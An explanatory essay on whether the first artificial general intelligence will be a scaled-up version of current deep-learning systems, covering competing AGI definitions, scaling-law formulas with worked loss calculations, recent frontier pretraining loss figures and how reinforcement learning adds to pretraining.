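# Could the first artificial general intelligence be a scaled-up version of today's AI systems?

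## What the forecast claims, and the ideas needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as a competent person. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1997. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently a few years later, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal. Many people in the field expect them to reach it by continuing their current work with more computing power, more data and steadily better methods.

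The scale-up view is the forecast that the first AGI will be a very large, costly extension of current deep-learning systems. It is harder to test than it sounds, partly because it combines several predictions and partly because people who argue about AGI often mean different things by the term.

### How today's systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes numbers through many simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the network's parameters. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives 1.8 trillion as the best public estimate for its successor, GPT-4. A training program sets the parameters automatically. It measures how wrong the network's output is, shifts every parameter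 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, as Boaz Barak (2022) notes in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), gives rough figures for how many bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) the model still needs to pin down each character as it learns. Random guessing needs 8. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning vocabulary and spelling to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they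 sound human for a few lines at a time. People need about 0.7. Closing the small remaining gap takes most of what one would call understanding, such as knowing whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the sequence in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The model is pretrained, then practises solving problems in many settings, then goes through a last round of work on behaviour and usability. He said the gains from these stages multiply, because a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes in practice and learns faster from them.

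Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Running the finished model is a separate and much smaller expense. Producing one token takes roughly as many operations as the model has parameters, so a model 100 times larger takes about 100 times more compute to run. Training compute grows faster, because a larger model also needs more data to make use of its size. Barak calculates that if the data grow in step with the parameters, a model 100 times larger takes 10,000 times more compute to train. In 2020, training GPT-3 took a few million dollars of computing, while writing 100 pages with it used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. "Expensive AI" can therefore mean AI that is expensive to create or expensive to use, and the forecast is mainly about the cost of creating it.

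### Four claims in one forecast

Someone who holds the scale-up view is committed to four things:

1. Descendants of today's deep-learning systems are enough for AGI.
2. The gains come from more compute, more data and an accumulation of small algorithmic improvements.
3. The first AGI is very large and expensive.
4. No efficiency breakthrough gets there first.

Any one of these could turn out false while the other three hold.

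The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes sufficiency. According to R&D World, he argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, that sequence prediction is only one of the things it does, and that hybrid, modular systems are more promising. If he is right, a laboratory might still build such a hybrid in small steps and at enormous cost, with no sudden saving. But the sufficiency claim has no sharp boundary. Steven Byrnes, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, notes that an algorithms textbook contains thousands of ways to process information, and doubts that most of them translate well into a neural network's matrix multiplications. He allows that a network joined to other software could still reach AGI. Whether to call that a descendant of today's systems is partly a matter of taste, but it seems fair to do so as long as a large trained network does most of the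 processing.

The claim about small steps has a good recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pretraining, RL, test-time compute (computation spent while a model works on a problem) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working. Bob McGrew, who formerly led research at OpenAI, goes further in an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says AGI rests on transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, and holds that the fundamentals are in place. The claim would be refuted if AGI needed an ability that no amount of extra compute could provide, such as lasting learning from experience, and one new idea then supplied it. The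 resulting AGI could still be a deep network, and no cheaper than before.

The forecast that the first AGI will use more compute than today's systems could fail through ordinary progress alone. If methods became three times more efficient every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, then after four years a given ability would need about one-eightieth as much compute, without any breakthrough. An AGI that arrived late enough would therefore need little compute.

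Lastly, scaling might be able to produce AGI, but a more efficient method might get there first. Even then, the first AGI might not be small, because whoever found that method could use the resources it saved to build a bigger system.

Anyone who gives each claim an 80% chance and treats the claims as independent should give the whole forecast only 41%. The claims are not independent, so the right figure is probably somewhat higher, though still well below 80%.

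### What counts as an efficiency breakthrough

An efficiency breakthrough is a single change that cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 100 or more. That is far more than a normal year's algorithmic progress, but the exact threshold is a convention, and a fiftyfold jump would undermine the forecast nearly as much. Three cases show where the definition clearly applies and where it is less clear.

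The transformer is the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Older recurrent networks read text one token after another. A transformer lets every token draw directly on the ones before it, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Gwern thinks recurrent networks would probably have reached similar abilities with more compute, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency, but he gives no measured factor. Part of the advantage comes from keeping modern chips busy, which saves time and money but not operations, and the definition counts operations. The transformer's advantage may also differ between small and large models. It is therefore a candidate, and only measurement at a stated size can settle whether it qualifies. Its adoption did not make frontier AI small, since GPT-3, a transformer,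 was the largest neural network anyone had trained up to then.

Reasoning models are harder to classify. Developers use RL to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. On mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, such a model might match an ordinary one trained with far more compute, and the saving could exceed a factor of 100. The case for such a large saving is weaker on other tasks. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had become very good at training on tasks it could measure, but that the quality of a poem is much harder to grade. Some of the compute saved in training is also spent later, because a model that reasons for longer uses more compute each time it runs. By the definition, then, RL-trained reasoning may be a breakthrough for some abilities without being one for AGI, which requires the whole range.

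The last case is an imaginary AGI that runs on a laptop. Byrnes thinks something close to it is realistic. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that although the brain has 100 trillion synapses, it holds at most about 100 billion bits (some 12 gigabytes) of learned information that cannot be compressed further. He concludes that an ordinary gaming graphics card would probably be plenty to run a human-level AGI at human speed.

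This concerns running an AGI on a laptop, however, and whether the forecast holds depends on how that AGI was trained. If a company first trains a giant AGI at enormous expense and then trains a small model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation, the giant AGI came first and the forecast still holds. The case is different if the training itself can be done on the laptop. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second for a year performs about 3 × 10²¹ in total, a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-3. Training an AGI with so little computation would be a breakthrough.

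### Where the idea came from

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, asked whether people might build "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that doesn't depend on discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He saw no convincing reason why it could not happen, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think. He put the chance above 10%. That was enough for his purpose, because if AGI might look like a bigger version of known methods, researchers could start work on its safety at once. He did not claim that this was the most likely route. He expected the system to be trained with RL, and he left open whether the first one would be unusually large or whether someone would find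 a better method sooner.

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, reviewed seventy years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but progress stalled and more general methods that used far more computation overtook theirs. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed two decades later, with learning from self-play added to search. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually outperform the others. He names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

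"The Bitter Lesson" does not mention large language models, though people often cite it as an endorsement of them, and it gives no date for AGI. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human writing fits that aim awkwardly at best. His later praise of Marcus for arguing the limits of language models was therefore less of a reversal than R&D World suggested. Byrnes adds that one can fully accept the lesson and still think the winning general method will not be a deep neural network. Sutton's argument also relies on computation getting cheaper, whereas the scale-up view depends on companies continuing to spend more as well.

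Gwern's essay comes closest to the forecast people now make. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used much the same design, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. Gwern drew the strong scaling hypothesis from this and similar results. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The essay contrasts this with a weak version, which it attributes to DeepMind, where each component of intelligence scales but people must first invent the components one by one.

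The essay is less certain than its reputation suggests. Gwern admits that the argument from prediction to intelligence had always felt like a magic trick, and lists ways it could have failed: too little text in the world, models that memorize facts without learning to reason, or an architecture that stops improving. Gwern answers "I don't know" to the question of what abilities the next drop in prediction error would bring. The essay argues that large models will come before efficient ones, not that they are the only way, because it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". The best example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. After finishing it, its designers trained a second version from scratch with 20% of the original training, and it won 98% of its games against the first. They could not have started with the shorter training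 run, because it relied on what they had learned from the longer one.

That is a reason to expect large systems to come first. But in these cases the efficient version was developed from the large one, so the argument applies less to an efficient method that someone finds without starting from a large system.

### Which AGI?

How much of the forecast has already come true depends on what counts as artificial general intelligence, and public figures use very different standards.

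Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used the lowest bar for AGI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a definition of AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He then lowered the bar further by saying that the company need not last, so an app that went viral and soon folded would count. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he declared again that AGI had arrived, this time because of OpenAI's model Astra, which he said had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Marcus asked whether Huang might have a financial incentive, since he sells the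 chips. If one accepts Huang's verdict anyway, the scale-up view was right, because Astra is the kind of large descendant of today's systems that it predicted.

Brockman told Kantrowitz in the spring of 2026 that he was "basically like 70-80% there" on AGI. He offered no scale for the number and conceded that the question was more of a vibe than science. He described a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer but is still "jagged", meaning far better than people at some things and oddly poor at others. He also said explicitly that text models are "going to go to AGI", which is the plainest form of the sufficiency claim. Brockman is president of a company whose research depends on that claim.

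Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Marcus objects in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that using typical human performance as the standard quietly lowers the one he and Legg had set earlier. Legg does not think anyone has met even the lower standard. In September 2026 he called it premature to declare AGI achieved, despite the claims from Nvidia and OpenAI executives, CNA reports in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls*.

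Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the most demanding definition of AGI. He says it must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including those behind Einstein's physics, Mozart's music and an athlete's control of the body (transcribed in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Elon Musk replied that this defines superintelligence, because Einstein was an exception among humans (NewsNowGr, *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Musk's objection is reasonable if the aim is to match a competent person. The test is also strict because the writing that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what laboratories train on now. A system that passed would have to learn far more from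 each page, and added scale does not obviously provide that ability. Hassabis does not rely on scale alone. According to a HotNews.ro (2026) report on the "Einstein test", his approach combines the planning of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with large models such as Gemini.

The standard of a competent person across the full range of intellectual work lies between Legg's two levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, sets a similar standard, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The economist Basil Halperin thought AGI had not arrived by that standard as of September 2026, though he called the models astounding. Roytburg reports that Halperin had just asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and that it succeeded after he supervised it for three hours.

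The choice of bar for AGI also affects how likely the forecast is to fail. Under Huang's bar, it is too late for anything to overtake scaling. A bar closer to Hassabis's leaves more time for a rival method to appear, for someone to find a hundredfold saving, or for ordinary progress to make the first AGI cheap.

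## How prediction improves with more compute and data

Much of the confidence that more compute, more data and many small improvements will lead to AGI comes from how predictably language models improve as they are scaled up. When a laboratory enlarges a model and trains it on more text, researchers can use a short formula to forecast quite well how much its predictions will improve. They call such a formula a scaling law, although it is a curve fitted to experiments and nobody has derived its numbers from more basic principles.

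The formula forecasts the model's loss, which researchers measure on text that they kept out of its training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Lower loss is better, and a model with a loss of zero would give every correct token a probability of 1. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of tokens among which a uniform random guess would have the same loss. In this example the perplexity is 4. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

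### Building the formula

Even a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text would have some loss, because earlier words do not fully determine later ones. For example, hundreds of names could follow "She was born in the town of", and even the most intelligent model could not reliably predict which one. The average uncertainty that remains is the floor, E, and no model of any size can have a lower average loss.

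A real model has a finite number of parameters, N, so it cannot learn every regularity in the text. It tends to learn the most common ones first, and each later one helps less. Suppose the k-th most common regularity improves prediction in proportion to 1/k^(1+α). A model with room for only the first n then misses a total improvement roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This suggests a penalty for limited size of the form A/N^α. Michaud and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this argument in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The argument makes this form plausible, but other arguments lead to the same form, and only experiments can determine the exponent.

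Limited text has a similar effect. A model that has read D tokens has met common patterns thousands of times and rare ones perhaps never, which adds a penalty of B/D^β. Putting the pieces together gives

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A and B set how large the two penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink with scale. With α at 0.34, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size penalty and doesn't change the data penalty. All five constants apply only to one kind of network, trained in one way on one body of text. A better algorithm changes the constants, so the formula describes the effect of scale only while methods stay the same.

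Compute comes in through a second, simpler rule. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so training costs around six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the figure usually cited.

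On a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would reduce it as much as one per cent more data, that is, when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best model size N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both should grow with the square root of compute, so a laboratory with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text.

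### Two recipes for spending compute

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-3, training it on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

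Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments made to a model during training. Kaplan's team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. To test their finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, an earlier model four times larger. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad test of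 exam questions.

Prediction improved smoothly with more compute and data, but the first widely used scaling law was wrong about how best to scale, and laboratories spent a good deal of money following it.

### A worked example

Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Their sum, about 0.25, is the reducible loss, the part that more scale could remove. Adding E gives a total loss of 1.94, a perplexity of about 7. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, and the reducible loss falls to about 0.17. The table continues this calculation, with rounded figures.

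| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.088 | 1.778 |

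Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so halving that loss takes roughly 100 times the compute. Each further drop of the same size therefore takes far more compute than the last. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072. A second drop of 0.072 would require multiplying compute by another 35, and a third by another 3,500. A fourth is impossible because it would take the loss below its floor. The number of training tokens needed also grows, and the world may not have enough useful text to supply them.

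A small drop in average loss can come from a large drop on a few tokens, so these returns may be better than they look. Even a weak model correctly predicts most tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase. If the whole gain of 0.072 fell on one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would drop by 3.6, and the model would give the right answer about 37 times its previous probability. Gwern's argument that most of understanding lies in the last fraction of a bit depends on gains being concentrated in roughly this way. But the formula forecasts only the average loss, so we can't use it to tell which tokens improve.

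The constants need correcting as well. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted those points poorly. They also conflicted with the paper's advice, because they implied that the best use of Chinchilla's compute budget was a model of around 33 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The new fit puts E at about 1.82, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37, and implies that Chinchilla's mix of parameters and tokens was close to ideal. Hoffmann's team later attributed the error to a fitting routine that stopped too early.

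With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 instead of 0.25, and ten times the compute would lower it to 0.10. Halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of 100. Returns still diminish, but the correction moved the estimated floor by 0.13, almost twice the improvement that the original formula predicted from ten times the compute. Even on data they can inspect, researchers know how fast the loss falls with compute better than they know how far it can fall.

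Scaling laws have nonetheless predicted loss accurately at far more compute than was used to fit them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. A laboratory can thus estimate the loss a very expensive training run will reach before paying for it. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which is also the source of the most important loss figures now public.

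### Loss at the frontier

Laboratories rarely publish the loss of their best models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 OpenAI's models went below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76.

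All these values are far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, which is possible because each test set has its own floor. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, and the way a laboratory divides text into tokens also affects the figure. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know the floor for this test set.

Pachocki links abilities to points on the curve. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before an answer), which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another once it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki leaves two earlier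 models, GPT-2 (which could write coherent paragraphs) and GPT-3, off this scale because, given what they trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability.

Pachocki compiled this list afterwards, and he stresses that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a blunter reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and writes that he does not know what they will be. The formula can therefore forecast a model's loss with some confidence but not what the model will be able to do, which seriously limits its use for forecasting AGI.

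### Why the loss began to fall faster

The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted one straight line to the loss before that date and another to the loss after it. Their analysis, done for METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. That model reached a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

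From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the new pace, or in about a year and a half at the old one. But the fit is based on a handful of models from a single year, and 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as 4 to 10 times.

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only in smaller part to automation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then caught up. Around March 2026, where the curve bends, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, while outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time to fix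 the old problems, apply the accumulated research, and use computing capacity that OpenAI had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

Failed training runs are a plausible cause of a two-year delay. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* relays one unnamed person's account of how they happen. Many large models contain specialized sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some ways of balancing the load across experts let later tokens influence where earlier ones go, so during training the model gets information about later tokens that it won't have in use. Rounding errors can also cause problems. When a program adds up many small numbers in a low-precision format, the total can grow so large that further additions are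 rounded away, and a bug of this kind reportedly spoiled the early training of GPT-4. The same person expects new faults at every new scale. Scaling laws describe runs that work, but getting a larger run to work is apparently a research problem each time.

OpenAI's figures offer some support for the catch-up story. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the loss fell by 0.08 in roughly a year, more than three times METR's rate for the period before the break. Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started falling again with GPT-5.3. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, it fell by an average of between 0.05 and 0.06 a year. On this view, the flat years need explaining as much as the steep one.

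Of the possible explanations, help from AI would matter most for the future, because it will probably grow, while a backlog runs out. Pachocki confirms that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he warns that it will contribute far more. But if AI help were the main cause, other leading laboratories should show a similar break at about the same time, and Anthropic provides a comparison.

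Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. The figures 机器之心 gives only partly support its description of Anthropic's curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or 0.02 a year, with a flat stretch at 0.279 across three Sonnet models. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, it fell to 0.237, or between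 0.02 and 0.03 a year. The steepening is mainly in Anthropic's unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. That is a real increase if it lasts, but it is based on three models and is much milder than OpenAI's.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds a similar mismatch in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Each company's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when coding agents were still weak, and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it began training reasoning models on a large scale, as OpenAI had, and not because AI was doing the research. The evidence about pretraining is indirect, because the index also reflects everything done after pretraining. Still, in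 both comparisons AI assistance looks more like a contributor to the 2026 break than its main cause.

The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether its figures correct for that. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045 at GPT-4's level, without the model getting any worse. That would cancel two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected change could therefore make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it could not by itself produce the fall in 2026.

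Part of the gain may also come from the choice of test material. A laboratory that puts more code into its training mix will do better on a codebase than on text in general, which is also why Pachocki considers the test unfair to GPT-2 and GPT-3. 机器之心 reports that METR found no matching acceleration in ECI. That would be expected if part of the gain were specific to the test, but also if the relation between loss and benchmark scores were not constant. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose, measured per character to remove the effect of the tokenizer.

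The best explanation on present evidence is that delayed research and compute arrived together, with the delay partly due to earlier failures. This fits OpenAI's own account, the timing of Spud and the weaker bend at Anthropic. It is also a reason not to extend the steep line far into the future. If the loss keeps falling at that pace through 2027, after OpenAI has used up its backlog, the case for AI assistance as the cause will be much stronger.

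### Compute, data or better methods?

OpenAI's figures support the expectation that scaled-up pretraining will keep working. After hardly changing for almost three years, the company's pretraining loss fell further in 2026 than it had over that whole period. Whatever caused the plateau, pretraining had not reached the lowest loss it could, although a reasonable observer might have thought it was close. OpenAI's best mathematical results came with the lower loss.

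They are much weaker evidence that the gains come from compute, data and an accumulation of small improvements. Hoffmann's formula relates loss to parameters and tokens, but OpenAI's graph relates it to dates, and Pachocki's essay doesn't give the parameters, tokens or training compute for the models on the graph. The same fall in loss on the graph could come from a larger run on a familiar design, fifty modest refinements, or one excellent idea.

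Because the floor is unknown, it is hard even to judge how much progress there has been. Researchers often express progress as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 29% of the reducible loss, as in the worked example. If the floor of OpenAI's test set is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took about 7 times as much effective compute. With a floor of 0.5 it took about 20 times as much, with 0.6 about 80 times, and with 0.7 about 4,000 times. The internal model's loss rules out a floor above 0.732, but no published result rules out any of these four values. The exponents come from a different body of text, so the multiples are only illustrative, but they show how heavily the estimate depends on the floor. A larger computer could account for the whole improvement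 if the multiple is near 7, whereas a multiple near 4,000 would mean that methods have improved enormously, and those improvements could include a hidden efficiency breakthrough.

Telling these cases apart would require plotting each model's loss against its training compute, and ideally a few runs in which a laboratory trained an old design and a new one with the same amount of compute. OpenAI presumably has such data, since it used similar comparisons to forecast GPT-4's loss. Even those measurements would cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of OpenAI's progress during the flat years, can leave two models with almost the same loss but very different abilities, as the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* confirm.

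## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

OpenAI and Anthropic take their loss figures from models that have only finished pretraining, so the figures leave out reinforcement learning (RL), as Kaplan points out. They also leave out test-time compute. OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from RL and test-time compute. The forecast that scaling leads to AGI therefore depends on whether these two also scale, and whether they count as scaling.

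### How a model learns from its own attempts

RL works best on tasks that a program can check. Suppose a competition mathematics problem has the answer 204. Training on it goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes sixteen solutions. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with 204 and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. It then shifts the parameters to make the tokens of the better attempts slightly more probable and those of the worse attempts slightly less.
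4. The model, with its parameters changed, goes on to the next problem.

In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, an attempt with reward r gets the weight

w = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If four of the sixteen answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, all sixteen get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

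Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. A model that succeeds once in a million tries would almost never have a success to learn from, which is one reason the method depends on good pretraining. Reinforcement learning also provides less feedback per token. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a 10,000-token solution is only marked right or wrong as a whole.

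Reinforcement learning (RL) can work remarkably well even with simple rewards. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that started from the company's pretrained model V3 and rewarded only correct answers and a prescribed format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, the share of problems the model solved on one try rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its solutions grew much longer during training, and it began going back to check its own steps, although the training rewarded neither habit directly. Sholto Douglas, who was scaling up RL at Anthropic, said that year in the interview with Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that RL could produce expert-level reliability given the right feedback loop, but that this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

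### Where RL flattens

Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single graphics chip, on measuring the returns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they fit the share of unseen problems a model solves, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL, R₀ the score before it starts, A the ceiling, M the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. With B at 1, a run that uses ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain, and one that uses a hundred times M achieves 99%, so more compute would add almost nothing. Many refinements to the training recipe only helped the model reach its ceiling sooner, but starting from a larger model raised the ceiling.

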